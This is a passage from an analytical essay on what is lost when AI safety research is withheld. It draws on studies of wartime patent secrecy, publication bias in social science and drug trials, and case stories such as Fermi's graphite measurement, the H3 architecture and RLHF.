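A war disrupts science in many other ways, so Iaria and colleagues allowed for changes that affected a whole camp, a whole field or one camp's scientists in a field. They also collected more than 6,500 obituaries to check that the scientists who depended on foreign research had not died at a higher rate. These checks make lost access a convincing explanation of the difference between biochemists and biologists. The comparison doesn't measure the total loss, because it leaves out any harm that both groups suffered equally, and it doesn't separate the effects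 of late journals from those of cancelled conferences and broken friendships.

### Where openness had a cost

The titles of papers from the two camps also became less alike after 1914, by about half a standard deviation. Iaria and colleagues point out that such divergence isn't necessarily bad for science. Two communities that cannot read each other's work may try different things, and one may find something a single community would have missed.

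Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested this in a field experiment. They recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a website that runs programming contests, to work for two weeks on a problem from Harvard Medical School. The contestants had to write a program to analyse genetic sequences quickly and accurately, and an automatic test scored every attempt. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked the contestants by skill and divided them at random into three groups of similar ability. In the closed group, contestants could see one another's scores but not programs. In the open group, everyone could read and reuse any program as soon as its author submitted it. The mixed group was closed for the first week and open for the second.

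| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contestants assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| Contestants who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The open group produced by far the best program with less than a third of the submissions. Thirty of its 33 active contestants read other people's programs, about 34 each on average. But openness seems to have weakened the incentive to work. Active contestants submitted an average of 3.9 programs each in the open group (standard error 0.14) and 6.9 in the closed one (standard error 0.42). Those in the open group also reported working fewer hours, 10.0 against 14.1, although only 60% answered that question.

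The difference in how many people took part is less certain. Boudreau and Lakhani report it as significant, but a simple calculation from the counts gives a gap of 5.3 percentage points with a standard error of 3.3, so the difference could be due to chance. Both groups competed for $1,000 a week in prizes, but in the open group half of that went to contestants whose earlier programs the winners had credited. The lower effort in the open group is therefore a response to both open programs and smaller top prizes.

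The evidence on variety is also mixed. The open group tried 30% fewer approaches than the closed group, and its submissions clustered more heavily on a few. But it tried more approaches per submission, and Boudreau and Lakhani acknowledge that lower effort may partly explain why it tried fewer overall. The clustering did no harm in this contest, because every program in the open group used an approach from the more promising half. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that on another problem an open group might settle on a poor approach too early.

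Keeping the groups apart stopped ideas leaking from one to another, but it left only one group under each rule. If one member of the open group had a lucky idea on the first day, everyone else in the group could copy it, so the perfect score may be largely due to one person. The standard errors for individual contestants do not account for this. The mixed group fell between the other two in entry, submissions, variety and best score, which is reassuring, but its median score was the highest of the three. Boudreau and Lakhani call the open group's better performance "not a generalizable finding". They put more weight on the finding that openness made it easier to reuse other people's work but reduced the effort people put into their own.

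The contest also compared early sharing with late sharing. Nobody in it kept a program secret permanently, so it is more relevant to an embargo than to a policy like MIRI's.

### Four conditions for measuring the cost

All three studies had a list of what people had withheld or lost access to. Who could see each item, or for how long, depended on something other than its value. The items later became available to the researchers, who could count the outcome.

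| Condition | Secret patents | Programming contest | First World War |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of the withheld items | Government records of about 75% of the orders | The website's log of every submission | The journals themselves |
| Assignment not driven by value | The filing date set the length of secrecy | Random assignment within skill levels | War and boycott cut off whole countries |
| Later disclosure | Most remaining orders ended in November 1945 | The researchers had every program | Journals arrived late and libraries kept them |
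| A countable outcome | Citations, new words | An automatic score | Papers, citations, Nobel nominations |

AI safety research has no such public list, and a result that nobody wrote up may be missing even from a company's own records. An unpublished result that nobody has listed is absent from any dataset, whereas Gross's data still included the secret patents he mistook for ordinary ones, so gaps in his list only made his comparison less clear.

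The second condition usually fails too, because laboratories choose what to withhold. A change of policy might avoid this problem. If a company introduced a six-month embargo, the papers it finished just before and just after the start date would probably be similar apart from the delay, much as patent applications from different years of the war were. Google DeepMind's reported embargo might allow such a comparison if the laboratory disclosed when it finished each paper and which ones it classed as "strategic". Authors could spoil the comparison by hurrying to finish papers before the embargo began.

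Even then, there might be too few papers to detect an effect. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 company papers. If half had come out before a policy change and half after, and about 86% had been cited at least once, as in Gross's main sample, the difference in the share cited would have had a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points. An effect as large as Gross's 12.9 points would have been hard to tell from chance.

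Later disclosure is the easiest condition for embargoed papers to meet, since they come out eventually, but permanent secrets never meet it. In his patent study, Gross left out the patents of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, because the government exempted them from the general release and they differed in kind from the rest. His estimate therefore doesn't cover the most sensitive secrets of the war. An estimate based on embargoed AI papers would likewise leave out whatever companies consider too dangerous ever to release, where the case for secrecy is strongest.

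AI safety has countable outcomes such as papers and citations, as other fields do, but safety itself has no agreed unit. Researchers can score some narrow tasks, such as blocking a fixed set of jailbreaks without refusing harmless requests. They could run a contest on such a task and randomly assign teams to many small open and closed groups instead of three large ones. This would meet all four conditions and show how much sharing helps teams that work on the same well-defined task for a few weeks. It would not show how much a company's secret harms the field over several years.

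### What might carry over to AI safety

The finding most likely to apply to AI safety research is that delaying publication temporarily reduces follow-on work. People cannot build on a result they have not seen, whether it concerns radar or language models. The loss is probably smaller for work with few potential users, such as MIRI's theories, than for a radar patent.

The losses from secrecy in AI safety may also be concentrated in the best research. If companies hold a large share of that research, a few withheld results could account for most of the loss. But Iaria and colleagues used almost a century of later citations to identify the best research of the 1910s, and nobody can yet say which 1% of current safety research is the best.

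Gross's result for government contractors weakly supports sharing research within trusted groups. Contractors could ask permission to disclose a secret invention, especially to military suppliers, and secrecy had no detectable effect on citations of their patents. This may be because the people most able to use the inventions already knew about them. If so, private sharing among AI companies could prevent some of the harm from not publishing. But the result could also be due to contractors having the government as a customer, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

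The contest's finding about effort probably applies better to companies than to academics. A company may invest less in a safety technique if its competitors can copy it the next day. Academics gain reputation when others use their published work, so openness may make them work harder, a possibility that Boudreau and Lakhani mention. The risk of settling on one approach too early may be greater in AI safety, because researchers often lack the reliable scores that showed contestants which approaches worked, and could all adopt a method that merely looks good.

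The sizes of these effects can't be applied directly to AI safety research. Gross's 12.9 points reflect more than two extra years of secrecy in the 1940s, and nobody knows how to convert that into the effect of a six-month embargo in a field where new models appear every few months. The delay of about 150 days for German journals in 1919 looks closer to such an embargo, but scientists had also lost their conferences and much of their personal contact with colleagues abroad. The long retreat of firms from affected fields is even less comparable, because a secrecy order took away a firm's patent and often its chance to sell the invention, while a company that keeps its own safety technique secret can still use it.

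None of the three studies measured the harm that secrecy prevented, so none estimated a net cost. Gross came closest, finding that new words from the titles of secret patents were no more common than others in books and other patents before 1945, and that their use then jumped. He reasonably concludes that the secrecy orders kept sensitive technology out of public view. To show that the orders also prevented harm, someone would have to establish that Germany or Japan would otherwise have learned of the inventions in time and been able to use them.

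## Survivorship bias and the direction of the error

Outsiders have no list of withheld AI safety results like the one Gross had for wartime patents. They usually judge withheld results by the few that surface later, when someone leaks them, a former employee describes them, or the group publishes them. Those few may be very different from the results that never surface.

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that remain visible. The houses still standing from 1900 can make the builders of that time look better than they were, because the badly built houses fell down long ago. Publication bias is the tendency for some kinds of results, usually positive ones, to be published more often than others. If twenty teams test whether a useless pill affects sleep, about one of them will find a statistically significant effect by chance. If only that team publishes,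 the only study in the journals will wrongly report that the pill affects sleep.

Publication bias comes from what researchers and journals do, while survivorship bias is a mistake in reasoning. A reader who knows about the other nineteen sleep studies can avoid the mistake, even though the journals are as lopsided as before. Both biases can distort an estimate of how much is lost by withholding research, because survivorship bias affects which secrets an outsider has in mind and publication bias affects what the outsider thinks sharing them would have achieved.

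### One hundred withheld results

Suppose AI companies have withheld 100 safety results: 5 major, 25 useful and 70 minor or wrong. The table gives the average number that would become public in two situations, one where major results tend to get out and one where companies guard them most closely.

| | Withheld | Surface if major results get out | Surface if companies guard major results |
|---|---|---|---|
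| Major | 5 | 3.0 (60%) | 0.25 (5%) |
| Useful | 25 | 2.5 (10%) | 2.5 (10%) |
| Minor or wrong | 70 | 1.4 (2%) | 7.0 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 6.9 | 9.75 |
| Major results as a share of the total | 5% | 43% | Under 3% |

The same set of withheld results can make secrecy look more or less harmful than it is, depending on which ones surface. If major results get out, about 7 results surface and 43% of them are major. An outsider who takes these as typical will think that companies routinely withhold major results, and will overestimate the harm of secrecy. If companies guard the major results, about 10 surface and under 3% are major. The outsider will then think that companies mostly withhold minor results, and will underestimate the harm.

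Suppose the field loses 50 researcher-months when a company withholds a major result, 5 when it withholds a useful one, and none when it withholds a minor or wrong one. The average loss over all 100 results is 3.75 researcher-months. Among the results that surface, the average is about 24 if major results get out and about 2.6 if companies guard them. The outsider therefore overestimates the average loss more than sixfold in the first case and underestimates it by about a third in the second.

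Adding up the known cases produces a different error. The true total is 375 researcher-months, but the surfaced results account for only about 163 in one situation and 25 in the other. The sum is too low in both, as long as the outsider estimates the loss from each case correctly and no withheld result would have done harm if published. A critic who knows a few spectacular cases can therefore overestimate the loss from a typical withheld result and underestimate the total.

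The outsider can't tell from the surfaced results which situation they are in. In the example, seven results are visible, three of them major, when major results get out. But a group of companies with 69 withheld results, 30 of them major, would on average produce about the same numbers if every result had a 10% chance of surfacing. And if companies guard major results as closely as in the example, there is a 77% chance that none of the example's five major results surfaces, in which case the outsider would see the same number of major results as if none existed.

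Both patterns probably occur in AI safety, for different kinds of withheld result. A group that keeps results secret on purpose has most reason to guard those that competitors or attackers could use, as the US government did with the Manhattan Project's patents. Judging deliberate secrecy by the secrets that surface may therefore underestimate the loss. For results that nobody wrote up, the same method may overestimate it, because people have little reason to dig one out unless later events have made it look important.

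Average delays calculated from known cases are also likely to be too short, because outsiders can measure a delay only after the result surfaces. A result kept secret from 2020 until 2040, for example, would not yet appear in anyone's data.

Claims about the benefits of secrecy face similar problems. People remember published techniques that criminals misused and forget supposedly dangerous papers that did no harm, so they overestimate the value of secrecy. They can also underestimate it, because when secrecy prevents a disaster, there is no event to observe. Nobody knows which error is larger.

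### Forgotten failures

Estimates of Y(shared), the outcome if a group publishes, come mostly from what happened to open work. This sample is also skewed, because people remember open projects that succeeded as proof that openness works, and forget those that led nowhere. Suppose that 5 of 50 open projects succeed. If people remember all five successes and only five of the 45 failures, open projects seem to succeed half the time, when the true rate is one in ten.

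Forgetting open failures would matter less if people forgot closed failures at the same rate, because the two errors might cancel. But an unannounced closed project can fail or succeed without leaving any public trace, and MIRI's well-documented failure is an exception. Comparing that failure with famous open successes would make secrecy look bad whatever its real effect.

*Reproducibility* (2025) says that AI researchers also seldom publish negative results, and blames rejection by journals, the time it takes to write up a failure and the few citations it attracts. These reasons come from research on science in general, and the claim is about AI as a whole, so the rate for AI safety could differ.

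Leaving a failure unpublished may do little harm. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that researchers were right to leave failures unpublished as long as finding a record of one took more effort than repeating the experiment. If language models make old failures easy to find, leaving them unpublished does more harm. The paper adds that AI systems trained on the scientific record inherit its bias towards positive results.

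### Two fields with a full list

Measuring publication bias directly requires a list of studies that does not depend on their results. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, used the archive of Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme sponsored by the US National Science Foundation. TESS runs survey experiments for academics on representative samples of American adults. From 2010, it accepted about 23% of proposals. Reviewers approve each design and TESS requires an adequate sample, so poor design is unlikely to be the reason a study stays unpublished.

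Franco and colleagues looked at the experiments that TESS ran between 2002 and 2012. They searched online for papers, read them, and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they had found none. For 221 studies, they could establish both the results and what had happened to the work.

| Result | Studies | Never written up | Written up but not published | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
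| Strong (supported all or most hypotheses) | 91 | 4 (4%) | 31 (34%) | 56 (62%) |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 (12%) | 32 (39%) | 40 (49%) |
| Null (supported few or none) | 48 | 31 (65%) | 7 (15%) | 10 (21%) |
| All | 221 | 45 (20%) | 70 (32%) | 106 (48%) |

Franco and colleagues found that strong results were about three times as likely as null ones to be published. Most of the unpublished null results were never written up. Among the studies that authors wrote up, 64% of the strong ones and 59% of the null ones were published, and the relation between result and publication was not significant. Editors may still have had an influence, since authors may have written up only the null results they expected a journal to accept.

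Franco and colleagues also had detailed emails from 26 researchers who had not written up a null result. Fifteen had given up because they believed nobody would publish the result, even when they found it interesting. Nine had put it aside for other projects. The other two later published papers that used smaller, less representative samples and supported their original hypotheses.

The study by Franco and colleagues is limited because they relied on researchers' own judgments of whether their results were significant, and excluded 21 studies whose results or publication status they could not establish. In *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2025) examined later TESS projects and found that scholars still failed to write up null results, but much less often than in the previous decade.

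Drug regulators keep a more detailed list. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register its supporting trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), state in advance how it will analyse each one, and submit the results even if they are bad. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the articles in medical journals.

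The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published as positive, and only 3 were published in line with the FDA's judgment. A doctor who read every article would have counted 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%, while the FDA counted 38 out of 74, or 51%.

Selective publication also made the drugs look stronger. Turner and colleagues measured benefit as the difference between the average results on the drug and on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation. This was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the full set of trials, so the published figure was about a third too high. The trials that reached journals averaged 0.37 on the FDA's figures, which means that leaving out the other trials added about 0.06 and the way articles reported the rest added about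 0.04. All 12 drugs still did better than placebo.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journal articles matched the FDA's assessment for all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones, compared with about one in ten negative trials of the older drugs. The exaggeration fell from 0.10 to 0.05. But the improvement was uneven. Journals published both positive trials of vilazodone and none of the five negative ones.

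### How much stays hidden

The share of studies left unpublished varied widely. About 52% of the TESS studies and 31% of the older antidepressant trials were not published in journals. Other medical research suggests a similar range. According to an article in the James Lind Library, an online collection on the history of medical trials, fewer than half of 29,729 studies reported in short abstracts were later published in full. The share also differed greatly between drugs within Turner and colleagues' 2008 data. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* puts it at 0% for fluoxetine and 67% for bupropion. If the share can differ this much between similar drugs under one regulator, none of these figures can be used as an estimate for AI safety.

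The share also depends on what counts as hidden. Of the 115 TESS studies that never reached a journal, 70 had been written up, and some outsiders may have read those papers or heard them at conferences. Only the 45 unwritten studies were clearly withheld, and counting just those lowers the hidden share from 52% to 20%. An estimate for AI safety would have the same problem with blog posts, workshop talks and papers that circulate among friends.

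Both studies undermine the assumption that most unpublished work is too minor to matter. The unpublished antidepressant trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients against 153. Leaving out 22 disappointing trials, each of which may look unimportant alone, changed how effective a whole class of drugs appeared. Franco and colleagues point out that if other researchers repeat a failed study and one of them gets a positive result by chance, that result will be the only one in print. The same could happen in AI safety if several companies found that a popular method doesn't work and none of them published the finding. The example of 100 withheld results would then underestimate the loss, because it counts the loss from minor results as zero.

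However, the bias in AI safety may not run in the same direction as in these two fields. Social scientists and drug companies mostly left out disappointing results, but AI companies may hold back their best techniques as well as their disappointing results. An outsider who corrected only for missing failures could therefore end up further from the truth.

### A trial that surfaced thirteen years late

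The harm from leaving a study unpublished can be hard to establish even after the study becomes public. Around 1980, doctors believed that drugs which suppressed irregular heartbeats would save lives after a heart attack. John Hampton and his colleagues in Britain tested one such drug, lorcainide, by randomly assigning 95 patients to the drug or a placebo. The drug reduced serious irregular heartbeats, but 9 of the 48 patients who took it died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo.

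Hampton told the story in the James Lind Library in 2015. The team attributed the deaths to chance, because they had not designed the trial to measure mortality and saw no pattern in the causes of death. The Lancet and two or three cardiology journals rejected the paper immediately. The manufacturer dropped lorcainide for commercial reasons, the team moved on to other treatments, and everyone forgot the trial until someone mentioned it at a coffee break in 1993. After more rejections, the team added "publication bias" to the title, and a journal accepted the paper.

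In that paper, Cowley, Hampton and their co-authors wrote that earlier publication "might have provided an early warning of trouble ahead" (quoted in *Reporting bias in medical research*). Doctors had used related drugs widely during the 1980s. Teo, Yusuf and Furberg (1993) reported that routine use of lorcainide's class of drugs was associated with more deaths after heart attacks.

The deaths in the trial were probably not due to chance. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* later calculated a p-value of 0.01, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur in about one in a hundred such trials if the drug had no effect on survival. Hampton thinks the drug was probably to blame, though he says nobody can know.

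The loss to the field is less clear. Hampton argues that the trial would have strengthened two reviews of earlier evidence. The first, from 1988, combined 14 trials and found that the drugs raised the odds of early death by about a third, with a plausible range from a 2% decrease to a 95% increase. By a rough calculation, adding the lorcainide deaths changes that range to an increase of 4% to 105%, which just excludes no effect. So the forgotten trial, with 95 patients, might have turned an inconclusive review into a warning. But the titles of both reviews mention only lidocaine, a related drug, so the reviewers might not have included a lorcainide trial even if they had known about it.

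Doctors might also have ignored the warning. The second review, from 1989, found significantly more deaths among patients who took the drugs, even without data from the lorcainide trial. *The true lorcainide story* (Chalmers, 2015) notes that doctors kept using the drugs despite such reviews, and that many patients would have lived longer if people had heeded the reviews. The trial might have had more influence in 1980 if it had led someone to run a larger one sooner, but nobody can say whether it would have saved thousands of lives or none.

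Lorcainide is also an example of survivorship bias. The team recognised the trial's importance because other evidence had by then shown that such drugs were dangerous. If the drugs had turned out to be safe, the nine deaths would have looked like bad luck and the paper would probably still be unpublished. Chalmers, who often uses the case to argue for publishing all well-conducted trials, calls it a "rare example" of researchers recovering an unreported trial. The case shows that an unpublished result can matter a great deal, but it is weak evidence of how often one does. The same is true of any single story that advocates choose.

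### No known total in AI safety

No comparable list of AI safety studies seems to exist. TESS has one because researchers need the programme to collect their data, and the FDA has one because companies need its approval to sell a drug. A company that studies its own AI models already has the computers and staff it needs, so it can start a study and abandon it without telling anyone.

We can't calculate the share of safety studies that went unpublished without knowing how many were carried out. Delaney and colleagues found 80 safety papers from three companies. The unpublished share would be 20% if those companies had carried out 100 studies, and 90% if they had carried out 800. Counting the published papers more carefully would not help us choose between these figures. The rates at which withheld results surface are just as uncertain, because calculating them requires knowing how many results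 were withheld.

Even inside a company, the total number of studies would be hard to define. A drug trial has a start date, a written plan and a main outcome named in advance. A safety team may try twenty small changes to a training method in a week, and could record them as twenty studies, one study or ordinary engineering. A register could supply a total only if people agreed on what counts as a study. It would also need to record what each team set out to measure. Turner and colleagues needed that information, which they got from the FDA's files, to show that 11 of the published articles presented unsuccessful trials as successes.

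## Anecdotes on both sides

Without a list of withheld results, people tend to argue from single cases. Advocates of openness can cite lorcainide, and advocates of secrecy can cite the atomic bomb. Most such stories are true, but people choose them because they are striking, so they are a poor guide to how often such cases occur.

### How little one example shows

Suppose someone searches 200 cases of withheld research for one in which secrecy did spectacular harm. If 2% of cases are that striking, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or 98%. If only 0.5% are, the chance is still 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%. The first rate is four times the second, but it makes finding a case only about 1.6 times as likely, so a listener who hears one story can hardly tell which rate is right. If they initially thought the two rates equally likely, they should now give the higher one a probability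 of about 61%.

The listener would learn more from the same cases if the searcher picked or reported them differently:

| What the searcher reports | Probability if 2% of cases are striking | Probability if 0.5% are | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one striking case among 200 | 98% | 63% | 1.6 to 1 |
| One case picked at random, which turns out to be striking | 2% | 0.5% | 4 to 1 |
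| Exactly four striking cases among 200 | 20% | 1.5% | 13 to 1 |
| No striking case among 200 | 1.8% | 37% | 1 to 21 |

A thorough search that found nothing would be the most informative, but few people write a post about one. A single story is also weaker evidence when it comes from a larger pool. A search of 1,000 cases would turn up a striking one 99% of the time even in the second world. People who argue about secrecy can search the whole history of science, so both sides will find examples.

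These figures assume that the cases are independent and that the searcher recognises spectacular harm when they see it. The second assumption is optimistic, because every story about secrecy depends on a guess about what would have happened without it.

### Graphite and the German reactor

The most famous story in favour of withholding research comes from the Second World War. A nuclear reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, so that they split more uranium atoms. Graphite was a cheap candidate. In 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured its absorption at Columbia University and found it low enough for a reactor to look feasible. Leo Szilard, a physicist who feared a German bomb, pressed them not to publish. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with it.

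Early in 1941 Walther Bothe made a similar measurement in Heidelberg and got a much higher figure, probably because his graphite contained impurities. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from a single plant in Norway that the Allies sabotaged and bombed. The project never built a working reactor. Fermi's team started a graphite reactor in Chicago in December 1942.

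People who tell this story as a success for secrecy assume that German physicists would have read Fermi's figure, noticed that it contradicted Bothe's, found the impurities and switched to graphite. This is plausible, since the United States was neutral in 1940 and German physicists were still reading American journals.

The best reply is that Germany already had the missing information. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, realised that impurities could explain the high absorption and reported this to the army's weapons office. The office apparently decided that making pure enough graphite would cost too much. If so, German officials had already heard and set aside what they would have read in Fermi's paper, although a firm American measurement might have been more persuasive than Hanle's report. Even with a reactor, Germany would have needed an enormous industrial effort to build a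 bomb before the war ended, and in 1942 the army concluded that the work would not produce a weapon in time.

So Szilard's silence may have changed nothing, but that doesn't make it a mistake. Suppose that publication had a 50% chance of correcting the German error, that the correction had a 20% chance of leading to a working reactor in time to matter, and that such a reactor had a 10% chance of leading to a bomb before the war ended. The chance that publication would have given Germany a bomb is then 1%. These numbers are invented, but if the real chance was anywhere near 1%, avoiding it was easily worth delaying a physics paper. The secrecy can therefore have been wise even if it probably had no effect, though the story is often told as if it showed that the secrecy did have one.

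Two other episodes from the same years show how secrecy can fail. Szilard had already asked for secrecy in 1939, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined and published evidence that a chain reaction might be possible. Within days, German physicists wrote to their government about uranium. Voluntary secrecy can fail when one laboratory refuses, and the others then give up the benefits of publishing for little gain. In 1942, after American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the gap in the journals, inferred that the Americans had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin about it. AI companies that suddenly stopped publishing on one topic could reveal secret work in the same way.

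Szilard also knew more than most people who decide whether to withhold research today. He had one adversary in mind, one number to keep secret and only a few laboratories to persuade. An interpretability researcher usually can't say who might misuse a finding, or how.

### The hungry hippos

A more recent story is about interpretability itself. Most language models are Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each token (a word or part of a word) with every earlier token. A text twice as long therefore takes about four times as many comparisons. State space models instead keep a running summary of the text, so they need less computation on long texts, but in 2022 they were clearly worse at language.

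In 2022 a team at Anthropic published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An induction head is a part of a Transformer that continues repeated patterns. If token A was followed by B earlier in the text, the head predicts B the next time A appears. The team presented what they called preliminary and indirect evidence that such heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. The evidence is causal for small models with only attention layers and correlational for larger ones.

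In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a test by asking small models to recall the token that had followed a special marker earlier in a sequence. Attention scored 100%, while two existing state space designs scored 36% and 7%. Guessing would score 5%. The failures suggested that the two designs lacked a way to remember the token after a particular event and a way to compare tokens across the text. Fu and colleagues built a new layer, H3, that could do both, and it scored 100%.

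H3 also did better on real text. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is, so lower is better. With models of about 125 million parameters, the better of the two older designs scored 24.0, H3 scored 21.0 and a Transformer scored 20.6, so H3 closed about 88% of the gap between the older design and the Transformer.

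Poli, Massaroli and colleagues then generalised H3 in *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023). They chose their design with the help of tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", the effort to reverse-engineer models. Their model matched a Transformer of 335 million parameters while using 20% less computing power. In their acknowledgements, quoted in the forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, they say the work "would not have been possible" without, among other things, research on how Transformers work internally.

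Until then, according to the post, the worry that interpretability would help capabilities research had been mostly theoretical. The H3 paper made the post's author take the downsides of publishing more seriously. But the author also expected the two papers to have little effect on the pace of AI, and thought the cost of keeping interpretability private was "really high".

The story depends on H3 coming much later, or not at all, if Anthropic had not published its paper. The credit lines support this a little, but acknowledgements tend to be generous, and the H3 paper lists other sources. Fu and colleagues took the multiplications in their layer from linear attention, an earlier variant of attention that needs less compute. They credited their second test, in which the model must recall several pairs of items, to a different paper. They already knew that state space models lagged behind on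 language, and someone looking for the reason might well have tried a memory test without Anthropic's help.

Fu and colleagues' own results also show that part of the success had little to do with induction heads. H3 drew notice because a hybrid, with two attention layers and H3 everywhere else, beat the Transformer by 1.0 points of perplexity (19.6 against 20.6). But when they used one of the older designs in place of H3, the hybrid scored 19.8, so 0.8 of the 1.0 points were available without the new layer. The lessons from interpretability added very little to the H3 hybrid, although they mattered a great deal for models without any attention.

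One commenter on the post replied that authors had credited interpretability for capability advances before, but that none of those advances had contributed to the best models, as far as the commenter knew. Most clever designs stop helping once models grow larger. The commenter concluded that each case gives "very little signal", and that H3 should not change anyone's view much in either direction.

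The commenter was right to apply this to both sides. If one in a hundred promising designs lasts, and interpretability has inspired ten, the chance that none of the ten has lasted is 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. If interpretability made a design twice as likely to last, the chance would still be 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. Finding that none has lasted shouldn't reassure anyone much, because it is almost as likely in the more worrying case. The commenter also pointed out that a single lasting advance could have a very large effect.

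H3 may have stayed influential for longer than people expected in 2023. A survey of the field, *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), calls it the first model to close most of the gap in language performance between state space layers and attention. The survey also names a direct descendant of H3, but it comes from FlashConv, the H3 paper's method for running state space models efficiently on graphics chips, and that method has no obvious connection to induction heads. The designers of Mamba, the best-known later state space model, borrowed from H3's layout, and one of them had been an author of the H3 paper. Companies such as AI21 Labs have since released models that mix Mamba layers with attention. The largest companies no longer publish the designs of their leading models, so nobody outside them can say whether those models use anything similar. This secrecy hides part of the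 evidence about whether publishing safety research is dangerous.

The same discussion includes an example that favors publishing. Published interpretability work also led to a method for steering a model by adding a chosen direction to its internal activity while it runs. One commenter called this the only new alignment method that they knew of to come from interpretability. Another replied that a second team had developed a similar technique at about the same time, inspired by a study of a small model trained on the board game Othello. The second case is further evidence that open interpretability work helps alignment, but it weakens the claim that any particular paper was necessary.

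The commenters disagreed about which kind of example is more common. One asserted that papers using interpretability for capabilities vastly outnumber papers using it for alignment. A count would be useful but would have its own bias, because academics who design a new architecture cite what inspired them, while a company that uses a published finding to fix a model's behaviour may tell nobody.

### A safety method that built an industry

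Both sides cite reinforcement learning from human feedback as evidence. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a version of the method that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people judge, about 900 times, which of two attempts looked better. They hoped to give AI systems goals that nobody could write down as a formula. Five years later OpenAI applied the method to language models, and people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI then released ChatGPT in November 2022.

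One side concludes that publishing safety research started a commercial race. The other can answer that publication gave every developer a practical way to make models refuse dangerous requests and let outsiders study the method's flaws, such as sycophancy.

*On closed-door AI safety research* refers readers to a 2023 review by Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper. Christiano stood by his decision to work on the method. He argued that the work had probably not sped up AI much, partly because companies had other ways to make their models useful. He also thought holding such methods back would leave an overhang, in which people underestimate what models can do and progress is more abrupt once they find out. He did not claim that all research on human feedback is beneficial.

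Critics reply that ChatGPT's success attracted more money and competitors than any earlier product had, so bringing it forward even slightly may have mattered. Christiano is also judging his own work. His point about alternatives has some support, since Google researchers had shown in 2021 that a model could learn to follow instructions from written examples, without anyone ranking its answers. But nobody can test whether 100 million people would have signed up for such a model in 2022 if it had taken ChatGPT's place. The overhang argument is even harder to test, because it compares a gradual history with an abrupt one that never happened.

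Much of this dispute is about whether anyone should have developed the method, rather than whether they should have published it. OpenAI could still have launched ChatGPT if it had kept the method secret. The 2017 paper had authors from both OpenAI and DeepMind, and two of the OpenAI authors, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, later helped to found Anthropic. So the three companies that later led the field would each have had people who knew the method well, even if the paper had never come out. Secrecy would mainly have kept the method from universities, smaller companies and companies that started later.

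This makes the case weaker evidence than it first appears for either withholding or openness. If the paper had been withheld, the main competitors could still have raced, and the companies that trained the most capable models could still have made them better behaved. Publication changed what everyone else could do. Whether that was good depends on how one weighs more outside scrutiny against more companies able to build a useful chatbot.

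### What OpenAI's staff say

Some anecdotes are about how much research companies withhold, rather than the consequences. In July 2025 Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had recently left OpenAI, wrote that many people there were developing safety systems and that "most of the work which is done isn't published". When this came up on a forum, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that most of the company's research relevant to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) is published. Gao also wrote that he had never met pushback when publishing work that drew attention to such risks. Steven Adler, a safety researcher at OpenAI from 2020 to 2024 who posts on the forum as sjadler, then reported that he had met pushback "in a few different projects and contexts".

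These statements seem to conflict, but all three could be true, because the speakers may be using different totals. French-Owen was talking about all safety work, and he said that most of what he saw concerned practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and political bias. Gao was talking only about existential risk. He added that the unpublished work was mostly on the practical side, and that there wasn't much of the other kind at all. With invented numbers, the company's output might look like this:

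| | Projects | Published | Share published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical risks | 90 | 20 | 22% |
| Existential risk | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| All safety work | 100 | 27 | 27% |

French-Owen and Gao would both be right, because most of the work is unpublished but most of the work on existential risk is published. Adler could have met pushback on three of the seven published papers, since pushback doesn't always stop a paper. Someone who quoted only French-Owen would report that OpenAI withholds 73% of its safety research, while quoting only Gao would give 30%.

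The published share of each category depends on how projects are classified as well as how many are published. French-Owen listed the use of models to create biological weapons among the practical risks, but many researchers would count it as an existential one. Suppose that 15 of the 90 practical projects are about biological weapons and that OpenAI has published none of them. If those projects were counted as work on existential risk, the published share of that work would fall from 70% to 28% (7 of 25). OpenAI would no longer have published "most" of it, even though the same projects had been published.

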